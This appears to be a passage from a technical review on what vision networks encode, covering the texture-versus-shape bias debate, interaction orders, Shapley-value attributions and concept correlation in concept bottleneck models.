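A network can encode an object's typical colour even when the picture contains no colour. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) collected images of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, such as bananas. They turned the images grey, evened out the brightness, and trained linear probes to predict the typical colour from a network's activations. They tested each probe on kinds of object it hadn't been trained on.

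For one version of DINOv2, the best probe was right 77.0% of the time with colour images and 43.8% with grey ones. Always choosing the most common colour would have been right about 14% of the time. The researchers repeated the test with recoloured objects to rule out leftover traces of the original colours. After conversion to grey, probes could still predict an object's typical colour but not the colour it had been given.

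Information about "yellow" in a layer may come from recognising a banana rather than from yellow pixels. If a concept matches yellow things, one can turn the pictures grey and check whether it still matches them.

### Interaction orders

Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs*, describe what a network encodes by how much of the picture has to work together. They divide an image into 1,024 small squares and mask some of them. Let $v(S)$ be the network's output when only the squares in the set $S$ are visible. The joint effect of squares $i$ and $j$ is the amount that $i$ adds to the output when $j$ is visible, minus the amount that $i$ adds when $j$ is masked:

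$$\Delta v(S,i,j) = \bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr] - \bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

If the output is 1 for $S$ alone, 2 with either square added and 5 with both, the joint effect is (5 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 2. The *interaction of order m* is the average of this effect over all sets of $m$ other squares:

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\bigl[\Delta v(S,i,j)\bigr].$$

Low orders measure whether two squares interact when little else is visible, as in a small patch of texture, and high orders measure whether they still interact when most of the picture is visible. Cheng and colleagues call an image's concept global if interactions are strong with 90% of the squares visible, and local if they are weak. To separate shape from texture, they check the confidence of two other networks, one biased towards shape and the other towards texture.

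| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Rape blossoms, stone walls | A red-breasted merganser on the ocean |
| Shape | Mountain bikes, rocking chairs | Hourglasses, irons |

A few square centimetres of rape blossom look like the rest of the field, so the network needs only a small part of the field. Hourglasses all have nearly the same outline, and the network seems to respond to this outline as a whole. A mountain bike looks different from different angles, but its parts remain recognisable. For the merganser, the network depends on the combination of bird and water, and removing either hurts recognition.

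Cheng and colleagues tested the link between interaction order and size with pictures of bird heads. Some networks had to distinguish whole heads from partial ones, which requires information from the entire head. Others only had to detect a head, for which an eye or beak is enough. As predicted, the networks that needed the whole head had stronger high-order interactions.

The terms don't quite have their usual meanings. "Global texture" in the merganser example means a relation between an object and its background, not a pattern on the bird's surface. The order of an interaction can't distinguish texture from shape, so this half of the classification depends entirely on the two additional networks.

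Interactions are effects on the network's output, so unlike the neuron counts of Islam and colleagues, they are evidence that the network uses information as well as encoding it. But masking a square removes its colour, its texture and any contour that runs through it, so a strong interaction between two squares of the hourglass can't show whether the network relies on the curve of the glass or the colour of the sand.

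## Whether image classifiers rely on texture or on shape

One way to test whether a classifier depends more on texture or on shape is to combine the shape of one class with the texture of another in a single image, which measures *preference*. The other is to weaken one aspect of an ordinary photograph and count the classifier's errors, which measures *reliance*. The two methods have led to opposite conclusions about ResNet-50.

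### Cats with elephant skin

The claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture comes mainly from Geirhos and colleagues. In 2018 they took 160 pictures of objects on a white background, ten from each of 16 categories such as bird, bottle and truck, and turned them into black silhouettes and line drawings. Networks recognised far fewer of these than people did. But a network trained only on photographs may do badly on any drawing, even if it has learned a lot about shape.

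They therefore made *cue-conflict* images, such as the cat with elephant skin, which look more natural than drawings. They used style transfer to repaint the 160 objects with textures from 48 pictures, three per category. All four networks in the experiment had correctly classified every object and texture picture before the mixing.

Participants read beforehand that there was no right or wrong answer. They saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score is the share of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture.

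If a network picks the shape's category for 20 of 100 images, the texture's for 60 and some other category for 20, its shape preference is 20/80 = 25%. People had a shape preference of 96%, GoogLeNet 31% and ResNet-50 22%. A substantial share of answers matched neither category, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

To test whether the preference came from the training photographs, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Surface patterns then no longer predicted the label. The test images had been made with a different style-transfer program, so a network could not do well on them just by learning one program's quirks. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape preference of 81%.

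Repainting seems to remove local clues. A BagNet that can process only patches 9 pixels wide had the right class among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary pictures, but a BagNet trained and tested on repainted pictures did so for only 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures also generalised better, reaching 83% on ordinary photographs by the same measure, while one trained on ordinary photographs reached 16% on repainted ones. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures was also more robust to most kinds of distortion, though less robust to blur.

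### Preference without reliance

Geirhos and colleagues presented these results as support for the "texture hypothesis", the idea that textures matter more than global shapes when convolutional networks recognise objects. This claim is broader than a preference for texture in images whose texture and shape conflict.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat 3 points for its fur and 2 for its outline, and needs 1.5 points to answer "cat". If someone replaces the fur with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network answers "elephant". A network that always worked like this would have a texture preference of 100%. But if someone smooths away the fur in an ordinary photograph, the outline still provides 2 points, and if someone removes the outline instead, the fur still provides 3. Either is enough to answer "cat", so the network would lose no accuracy without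 one of them, and its reliance on each would be zero.

### Three objections to the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues make this distinction and also object to how Geirhos and colleagues ran the experiment. Their first objection is that style transfer doesn't produce pure texture, for example when it repaints a boat with a picture of chairs.

Their second objection is that style transfer changes the texture of the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up evidence from all positions, so a texture that fills the whole picture has an advantage over an outline that occupies a small part of it. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) supports this, showing that every model's shape preference rose as the background texture was made less salient.

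The third objection is that the human participants clicked on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. This can't explain the networks' answers, but it could exaggerate the gap between networks and people. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names in their own experiment, but they didn't use conflict images, so the effect of the icons remains unknown.

People may also have chosen the shape because they couldn't make out the texture. Kim and colleagues, who count only repeating patterns as texture, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time.

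### Weakening one aspect at a time

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues collected 800 photographs from 16 categories of the same kind. They suppressed global shape by shuffling large tiles, local shape by shuffling small tiles, texture with the bilateral filter, and colour by converting to greyscale. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for 200 milliseconds. The numbers below are the share of its original accuracy that each classifier kept.

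| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

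Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The results barely depend on how they counted correct answers. They counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When they instead took the highest-scoring category as the network's answer, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 36% of its accuracy without local shape and 84% without texture.

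A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so the network could lose some evidence and still be right. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where telling the classes apart is also harder, it kept an average of 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. It depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the classes. It relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebras, spiders' webs, stone walls and guacamole. This makes sense, since a photograph of a stone wall cut into tiles and shuffled still looks much like a stone wall.

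The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so their difference must come from training. Burgert and colleagues suggest that longer and more varied training teaches a network to use more kinds of evidence. They also acknowledge that these networks may simply have learned to handle cut edges, because modern training often covers part of a picture or pastes in a piece of another.

CLIP, which learned from captioned images, came closest to the human results. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), networks trained with the help of language also shifted towards shape, while standard networks mostly followed texture. That comparison used a new set of images with conflicting textures applied to objects, so researchers still use conflict tests alongside suppression.

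### How much each change removes

Comparing 28% with 80% is fair only if shuffling and filtering are about equally destructive. Burgert and colleagues' measurements on 800 ImageNet photographs suggest that they are not. Each score below is the share of the original texture or shape measurement that remains after shuffling or filtering.

| Change | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
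| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Non-local means filter | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Shuffled tiles, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotated tiles, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Burgert and colleagues chose the bilateral filter because it offers the best balance between removing texture and preserving shape. But the filter removes only 48% of the measured texture, while shuffling removes 82% of the measured shape. ResNet-50 may therefore have kept 80% of its accuracy because about half of the texture remained. Box blur removes about as much texture as shuffling removes shape, but it also removes most of the shape, so a drop in accuracy after box blur would be hard to interpret.

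The non-local means filter, which Nauta and colleagues used to test prototypes, preserves as much shape as the bilateral filter but removes less texture, though the exact scores depend on the filter's settings. A small response to this filter is therefore weak evidence that a prototype doesn't depend on texture.

The texture and shape scores are also on different scales. The texture score measures fine detail anywhere in the image, while the shape score compares edges at the same position before and after the change. Shuffling moves each tile's contours without erasing them, so a shape score of 0.18 may exaggerate the loss of shape information.

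Shuffling also adds straight lines where tiles meet. To estimate their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied these lines onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the accuracy of the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original level, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. The lines could therefore account for about half of the loss, although they also interrupt some real contours. The newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% of its original accuracy with the lines and 35% with shuffling, so most of its loss came from the rearrangement.

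### Matching the damage

One way to make the comparison fairer is to adjust the changes until they remove equal amounts of useful information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried this on 800 photographs from 16 categories. They measured each photograph's brightness patterns at several scales, separately for each colour channel and for 21 regions. They then found the combinations of measurements that best separated the categories in the unaltered photographs.

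Let $S_B$ be the spread between the category averages and $S_W$ the spread of photographs within their categories. The ratio $J = S_B/S_W$ is large when the categories form tight, distant clusters. The *Semantic Degradation Index* is the share of this separation that a change destroys:

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

If a blur lowers $J$ from 5 to 3, its index is 0.4, so one should compare it with a change to shape that also has an index of 0.4. Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to disrupt texture and *grid distortion*, which bends the picture smoothly without cutting it, to disrupt shape. At similar index values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur than from the distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

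Replacing the bilateral filter and the shuffled tiles with other changes may explain much of the disagreement, so the reversal may not come mainly from the matching. Jiang and colleagues also report a test at one fixed setting for each change, chosen before any matching. In that test, four of the five convolutional networks already did worse after the blur than after the distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% after the blur and 72% after the distortion.

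The blur also damages shape. At the fixed setting, it reduced the two measurements that make up the shape score to 0.79 and 0.57 of their original values, so some of the accuracy lost after the blur could come from fainter contours.

One weakness of the index is that Jiang and colleagues fit the combinations to the same 800 photographs on which they calculate it, starting from up to 512 summary measurements. With so many measurements and so few photographs, the combinations probably fit some chance features of those photographs. Almost any change would then seem to reduce the separation, even if it removed nothing that a classifier needs. Two changes with the same index could also remove different amounts of the information a neural network uses, because the network relies on other measurements. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the changes and measurements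 they chose, but they found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation.

### Photographs, medical images and aerial views

It is safer to compare the effect of one change on different kinds of images, because the change is then at least the same procedure each time. Burgert and colleagues did this for ResNet-50 on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. The collections have different numbers of classes, so they corrected for guessing:

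$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

If accuracy falls from 95% to 70% on a task with two equally common classes, the ratio of the two accuracies is 74%. Guessing would achieve 50%, so subtracting that from both accuracies gives a corrected ratio of 20/45, or 44%.

On ordinary photographs, shuffling reduced the networks' performance most, while the texture filter and greyscale conversion had little effect. On medical images, colour generally mattered most, which is plausible because pathologists often stain tissue and dermatologists judge the colour of skin lesions. But results varied between collections. The texture filter had a moderate effect on images of tissue and blood cells and little effect on images of retinas and skin, and the chest X-rays have no colour to remove. On aerial images, the texture filter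 substantially reduced performance in all five collections. So did greyscale conversion, perhaps because colour helps to distinguish types of land.

Burgert and colleagues attribute the result for aerial images to the classes, since fields and residential areas look more like repeated patterns than like objects with an outline. Scale may also contribute. A house only a few pixels wide loses its outline when a filter averages over a neighbourhood about 12 pixels wide, and the experiment counts this as a loss of texture.

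Training history also affects the results. Burgert and colleagues trained the medical and aerial networks from scratch, but most of their results for ordinary photographs come from networks first trained on ImageNet. When they first trained the aerial networks on ImageNet too, the damage from removing texture or colour shrank by up to 20%, but the order of the aspects mostly stayed the same.

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, found that reliance on colour depends more on the dataset than on the network's architecture. They tested networks on photographs in natural colours, in greyscale and with the colour channels switched, which could turn strawberries blue. Accuracy was highest for natural colours and lowest for switched ones. Networks trained from scratch lost far more accuracy in greyscale on 200 bird species than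 on 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may matter. Networks first trained on ImageNet relied less on colour.

### Recognising shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues also examine preference but reject the ratio that Geirhos and colleagues used. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has a shape preference of 80%, and so does one that gets 80% and 20% right, even though the second network recognises both far better.

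They also object to limiting the possible answers. Suppose a network's first three guesses for an image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". If the scoring accepts only the image's shape and texture classes, cat and dog, it counts "cat" as the network's answer. On conflict images, the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks they tested identified the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30% when the possible answers were limited. With all classes allowed, these figures fell to 4% and 21%.

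Kim and colleagues' own test, REFINED-BIAS, consists of 6,000 of their separate shape and texture images, with ten classes of each. They measured how much people agreed on what the images show using *Fleiss' kappa*, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.98 for the new shape images and 0.80 for the new texture images, compared with 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture in the conflict images.

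Instead of counting right answers, the test uses the rank $r$ of the right class among all the network's guesses:

$$\text{Shape-Sens} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{1}{r_{\text{shape},i}}, \qquad \text{Texture-Sens} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{1}{r_{\text{texture},i}}.$$

If the right class comes first, second and fourth in three pictures, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58, so a network gets partial credit when it ranks the right class below first. The preference for texture is Texture-Sens divided by the sum of both scores. Kim and colleagues call both scores sensitivities, although each measures how well a network recognises an aspect presented alone, not how it responds to a change.

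The reported texture preference for ResNet-50 is 0.49 on the new test and 0.77 on the older one. The scores listed for this network, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50 rather than 0.49. With either figure, ResNet-50 shows no preference for texture on the new test.

But no image in the new test combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as an hourglass shape with a strawberry texture. The number compares performance on two sets of pictures with different classes, so it doesn't measure a preference in the usual sense. If the researchers had picked textures that were harder to recognise, the same network would seem to rely more on shape. A network with equal scores on the two sets could still classify by texture whenever an image contains both.

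The separate scores are more informative than the ratio. Kim and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images. Its shape preference on the older test was 0.74, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary version, but on the new test it was worse at recognising both shapes (0.43 compared with 0.56) and textures. A version trained with a modern recipe had a slightly lower shape preference than the ordinary version on the older test, but its scores on the new test were clearly higher for both shape (0.83) and texture (0.67).

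Kim and colleagues checked their test on 32 versions of ResNet-50. As they expected, the preference moved towards shape in versions whose training discouraged the use of texture, while training against misleading changes made no significant difference. The test worked only with classes chosen for a distinctive shape or texture. With more ambiguous classes, even training designed to favour shape had no detectable effect.

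### The criticism of suppression

Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for fine texture and for relying on ratios. The first point agrees with the validation scores, which show that the bilateral filter leaves about half of the measured texture. The second is weaker, because Burgert and colleagues also report the accuracies behind the ratios. Each ratio is a network's accuracy on altered photographs divided by its accuracy on the originals, which is between 86% and 95% for all the networks, so a network that recognises few altered photographs can't get a high ratio.

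Kim and colleagues also ran the suppression test on the 32 versions of ResNet-50 and didn't find the shift towards shape that they expected from several kinds of training. This isn't strong evidence against the test, because people disagree about what the training does. A network that learns to recognise outlines on their own may also learn to use other evidence, so it need not lose more accuracy when someone shuffles an ordinary photograph.

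In another reply, *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) defends the original claim. Kayyam argues that background textures distort the earlier conflict test, and that the earlier suppression method leaves traces of the aspect it is meant to remove. Kayyam instead trained small networks on artificial 28-by-28-pixel pictures in which every square contained stripes and every circle contained dots, so shape or texture alone was enough to learn the task perfectly. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks mostly classified the pictures by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

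Kayyam concludes that the bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data won't remove it. The experiment shows that networks can prefer texture even when shape is equally predictive. But texture also did better than shape in a network without convolutional filters, so these filters can't be the whole explanation. The pictures may also make texture easier to use, because stripes fill the entire object, whereas a small square and a small circle differ mainly at the corners. In addition, a ResNet-50's shape preference rose from 22% to 81% after training on repainted pictures, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed bias. Kayyam answers that such training changes the behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, so the bias can return on new kinds of images.

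In the accompanying paper, *Position*, Kayyam attributes part of the dispute to a confusion between local contours and global shape. This fits the results of Burgert and colleagues. The texture hypothesis was about global shape, and their basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy without global shape and 80% without texture. Accuracy fell much more with tiles about 37 pixels wide, which break up beaks, wheels and handles. One can therefore say that the network relies on shape if these parts count as shape, but that it mostly doesn't if the word is reserved for the arrangement of the whole object.

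### From a whole classifier to one concept

Even settling whether ResNet-50 relies on texture or shape wouldn't show what a particular concept responds to. A classifier may identify the right species in a greyscale image even if its foot concept responds only to colour, because other concepts support the same answer.

If a classifier makes an error after an image's tiles are shuffled, it needs something that shuffling destroys, but the error doesn't show which feature was most affected. Suppose a species gets 4 points for its beak, 3 for the pattern on its breast and 2 for its feet, while the closest rival gets 6. If shuffling lowers the species' total from 9 to 4.5, the rival wins, whether the beak, the breast or the feet lost the most points.

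The difference in task makes it even riskier to apply the general results to the foot prototype. In the 16-category tests of Geirhos and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues, "bird" is a single category. Contours are very useful for telling a bird from a truck, but much less so for telling two warblers apart. The foot prototype comes from a network that has to name 200 species, using the dataset on which Singh and colleagues found a strong reliance on colour. A high importance score for hue is therefore compatible with the finding that ImageNet classifiers rely mainly on local shape.

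Islam and colleagues criticise earlier studies of texture bias for testing only the network's final answer, and they found that a network can encode shape but rarely use it. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) proposes comparing a network's shape preference with the proportion of its shape and texture neurons that encode shape. For ResNet-50, Islam and colleagues counted 349 shape neurons and 692 texture neurons, so this proportion is 34%, compared with a shape preference of 22%.

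A layer's strongest activations may also carry shape, while its weaker ones carry texture. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023), researchers generated some images to reproduce a network's strongest activations and others to reproduce its weaker ones. The first set showed the overall structure of the scene with little detail, and the second showed local textures. The same neuron may respond strongly to one photograph and weakly to another, so this doesn't divide the neurons into a shape group and a texture group.

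To find out what one concept responds to, researchers can apply the same changes but record the concept's score instead of the classifier's answer. The changes then need to be about equally strong. Nauta and colleagues compare a prototype's similarity at the same grid cell before and after a change, but shuffling may move the foot to the other side of the picture. The score at the original cell would then drop sharply even if the prototype matched the foot just as well in its new place. Researchers would have to search the whole shuffled image for the best match and use tiles small enough to cut through the foot.

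## Concepts that cannot be divided among colour, texture and shape

After measuring how a concept's score responds to changes in colour, texture and shape, one may want to sum up the results as shares, such as 60% colour, 10% texture and 30% shape. Such shares only make sense if the response is a sum:

$$R = b + f_{\text{colour}} + f_{\text{texture}} + f_{\text{shape}}.$$

Here $b$ is the score without any of the three aspects, and each of the other terms depends on one aspect alone. If the formula holds, removing the red from a foot lowers the foot prototype's score by the same amount whether or not the foot is webbed. Estimating the terms also requires images in which colour, texture and shape vary independently, and a response that comes from the foot rather than the rest of the bird. A single number per image must also be enough to describe the response, and any of these conditions can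 fail.

### Sums in activations and sums in scores

In *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, Taylor and Xu (2021) studied five convolutional networks. The networks represented colour and form almost independently in early layers, but the two interacted increasingly in higher layers. This interaction increased much more in networks trained to classify objects than in untrained ones. A sum of separate colour and form contributions is therefore most accurate for early units, but prototypes and most other concepts that people want explained come from late layers.

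CLIP, SigLIP and DINO also fit a sum only partly. Uselis and colleagues found that a closer fit in these models tended to go with better performance on unseen combinations.

Even if a layer's activations form a sum, the concept score may not. A concept vector preserves the sum, because multiplying it by a sum of activations gives the sum of the products, but ProtoPNet's similarity doesn't, because it involves a logarithm. Suppose a red webbed foot is at a squared distance of 0.02 from the prototype, which gives a similarity of 3.93. Removing either the red or the webbing adds 0.3 to the squared distance and lowers the similarity by 2.51, to 1.42. Removing both adds 0.6 and lowers the similarity by 2.97, to 0.96. The two separate losses add up to 5.02, which is more than the loss from removing both and even more than the original similarity.

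### When both are needed and when either is enough

Three different concepts could all give a red ball a score of 10 and give 0 to anything that is neither red nor round. The AND concept gives 10 only if the object is both red and round. The OR concept gives 10 if the object is red, round or both. The additive concept gives 5 for red and 5 for round.

For the AND concept, removing the red lowers the response by 10, and so does removing the roundness. These losses add up to 20, twice the original response. Dividing each loss by 20 gives colour and shape a share of 50% each, the same as for the additive concept.

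For the OR concept, removing either aspect alone doesn't lower the score, because the other still produces the full score, but removing both lowers it by 10. A researcher who changes one aspect at a time, as Nauta and colleagues do for prototypes, would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, takes combinations into account. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, explain it as adding the features one by one in a random order. Each feature gets credit for the change it causes when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. If $F(S)$ is the score when only the aspects in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ aspects, the value of aspect $i$ is

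$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[F(S\cup\{i\}) - F(S)\bigr].$$

For the AND concept, the first aspect added contributes 0 and the second contributes 10. For the OR concept, the first contributes 10 and the second contributes 0. Red and round each come first in half of the orders, so each has an average contribution of 5 for both concepts.

| | AND concept | OR concept | Additive concept |
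|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without red | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Loss without roundness | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Loss without both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value of red | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shapley value of roundness | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Interaction | +10 | −10 | 0 |

A different formula for the shares wouldn't help. Shapley values add up to the total change in the score, and aspects with interchangeable roles get equal values. Most people would want any shares to meet these two conditions. Red and round are interchangeable in all three concepts, and the total is always 10, so any method that meets the conditions has to give each of them 5. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the more general point that individual Shapley values cannot show whether features reinforce or duplicate each other.

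The last row of the table does distinguish the concepts. It shows the joint effect of red and roundness, using the calculation that Cheng and colleagues applied to pairs of image squares: the score with both, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither. This *interaction* is 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10 for the AND concept and 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10 for the OR concept. Dhamdhere and colleagues use interactions to build a fuller explanation. When it covers single features and pairs, each feature gets the score it produces alone and each pair gets its average interaction. For the AND concept, red gets 0, roundness gets 0 and the pair gets 10. For the OR concept, the values are 10, 10 and −10. The values for each concept still add up to 10.

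Shapley values can also hide which aspect has the larger effect. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of a function $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, where each variable is 1 for the case in question and 0 on average. Let $X_1$ stand for texture, $X_2$ for red and $X_3$ for roundness. The score is 3, and each aspect has a Shapley value of 1. But removing red lowers the score by 2, while removing texture lowers it by 1. The Shapley values are equal because the credit for a combination is split equally among its members, as *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) proves in general. *Shapley Sets* instead proposes grouping interacting variables, which would give 2 to red and roundness together and 1 to texture.

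Calculating interactions requires a picture for every combination of altered aspects. For colour, texture and shape, that is eight versions of each photograph, including the original. The five aspects that Nauta and colleagues studied would require 32 versions instead of six, or about 192,000 images for their bird dataset. This is feasible, but the side effects of the alterations would accumulate and the pictures would look even less natural.

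It is also unclear what it means for colour to be absent. Dhamdhere and his co-authors represent a missing feature by a stand-in, such as its average value in the training data. But a grey stand-in is still a colour. If a concept accepts balls of any colour except green, a red ball still fits the concept when it is turned grey but not when it is turned green. The interactions and the shares therefore both depend on which stand-in is used.

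### Listing combinations instead of shares

A logical formula can describe the AND and OR concepts exactly. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) extends the search for a neuron's best label from single labels to combinations with AND, OR and NOT. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) allows colours and shapes among the labels and gives the example "((Cat OR Car) AND White)". It also introduces an algorithm that is certain to find the best formula, which the usual search can miss because it keeps only the most promising formulas at each step. "Best" here means only that the formula overlaps most with the neuron's activity. If every red object in the probe dataset is round and every round object is red, "red", "round", "red AND round" and "red OR round" all fit equally well.

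Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, list combinations by intervening. They look for two kinds of minimal sets:

- A *sufficient* set keeps the model's answer the same when it is all that remains.
- A *contrastive* set changes the answer when it is the only thing missing.

For the AND concept, {red, round} is the only minimal sufficient set, while {red} and {round} are each contrastive. For the OR concept, {red} and {round} are each sufficient, and only {red, round} is contrastive.

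These sets require a yes-or-no outcome, such as a predicted class. Applying them to a concept score requires choosing a threshold above which the concept counts as present. With a threshold of 6, the additive concept looks like AND, because neither red nor roundness reaches 6 alone. With a threshold of 4, it looks like OR.

Canizales and colleagues erase concepts from a network's activations rather than from the picture. They use CLIP to turn words into concept vectors, then change an image's activations so that the score for the erased word becomes zero. In most of the cases they studied, ten or fewer sets of words were enough to cover every image, and sets of one or two words generally applied to more images than larger sets.

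However, for satellite images that a ResNet-18 correctly classified as annual crops, erasing "brown" changed the answer in every image, but so did erasing "box" or "tennis". The result for "brown" therefore doesn't show that the network depends on that colour. One possible explanation is that this erasure method keeps the scores of the other 299 words fixed. Many of the words have similar vectors, so removing one while preserving the rest can require a large and unusual change to the activations.

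### Aspects and attributes that occur together

Even when a concept's response is a simple sum of its responses to colour, texture and shape, it is hard to divide if these aspects always occur together in the training images. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, tested this on *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict a list of attributes and then predict the class from those attributes alone. They trained one on photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with 112 attributes. The annotations list which attributes are in each photograph but not where they are.

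The model predicted that one bird's bill was black, shorter than its head and "all-purpose" in shape. When the researchers removed the bill from the photograph, the model still predicted all three with high confidence. When they removed the whole head, it still predicted two of them. In this picture, at least, its output for "black bill" was not a response to black pixels on a bill.

One example doesn't show how common this is, so Heidemann and colleagues also compared pairs of attributes across the test set. They measured accuracy on photographs with both attributes or neither, and on photographs with only one. If a model detects each attribute separately, these accuracies should be similar. The gap was widest for pairs with correlations close to 1 or −1. The most strongly correlated pairs included a blue forehead with a blue crown, and yellow underparts with a yellow belly. A model could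 learn the colour of one part and use it to predict the colour of the other.

Traffic signs are an even clearer case, because only the stop sign is octagonal. A network can learn to recognise it without distinguishing the octagon from the word "stop". The dataset of red triangles, in which the vectors for colour and shape nearly coincided, had the same problem.

For a controlled test, Heidemann and colleagues rendered scenes with two to four objects from a set of six shapes, varying size, material and colour at random. In each training set, two of the shapes always appeared together. The researchers then tested the models on scenes in which all shapes occurred independently.

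| Shapes that always appeared together | Accuracy on the first | Accuracy on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |
| Sphere and cylinder | 71.7% | 70.9% |

An icosphere is a ball made of flat triangles, and a torus is a ring. A model that reports an icosphere whenever it finds a torus would be right 44% of the time if test scenes were equally likely to contain two, three or four different shapes. This is close to the 43.1% result, so the model had apparently learned nothing about icospheres. It seems to have learned something about both cubes and spheres, but neither properly.

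Accuracy can also fall on a third concept when two others always appear together. When cubes always appeared with toruses, accuracy on cylinders fell to 77.2%. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders share visual features, and that the model no longer learned these features well once it could ignore cubes. Training a separate model for each shape raised accuracy on cylinders by 21 points, which supports this explanation.

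An ordinary test set wouldn't reveal the problem, because it has the same correlations as the training set. A few training scenes that break the correlation help a lot. At a correlation of 0.88 between toruses and icospheres, accuracy on icospheres rose from 93.4% to 97.0% when the researchers gave more weight to scenes with only one of the two shapes. At 0.94, the same weighting raised accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6%. It can't work at a correlation of 1, because no scene has only one of the two shapes.

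Correlation can also affect Shapley values, depending on how one fills in missing aspects. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of red balls and blue cubes, and a concept scores 10 for red and 0 for blue, whatever the shape. If one edits the pictures directly, a blue ball scores 0, so colour gets all the credit. One can instead replace a missing colour with the colour that normally accompanies the shape. A ball then always counts as red, so knowing the shape is as good as knowing the colour. The average score is 5 and a red ball scores 5 above it, so colour and shape get 2.5 each, even though the concept doesn't use shape.

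### Content that the network infers from context

The missing bill suggests that a concept can respond to the surroundings of the thing it represents. Canizales and colleagues found something similar when they used an image generator to remove concepts from pictures. They erased the sea and freight from pictures of ships, the antlers and natural background from pictures of deer, and the driver and the car park from pictures of cars. In some pictures, they replaced the sea with dirt or grass.

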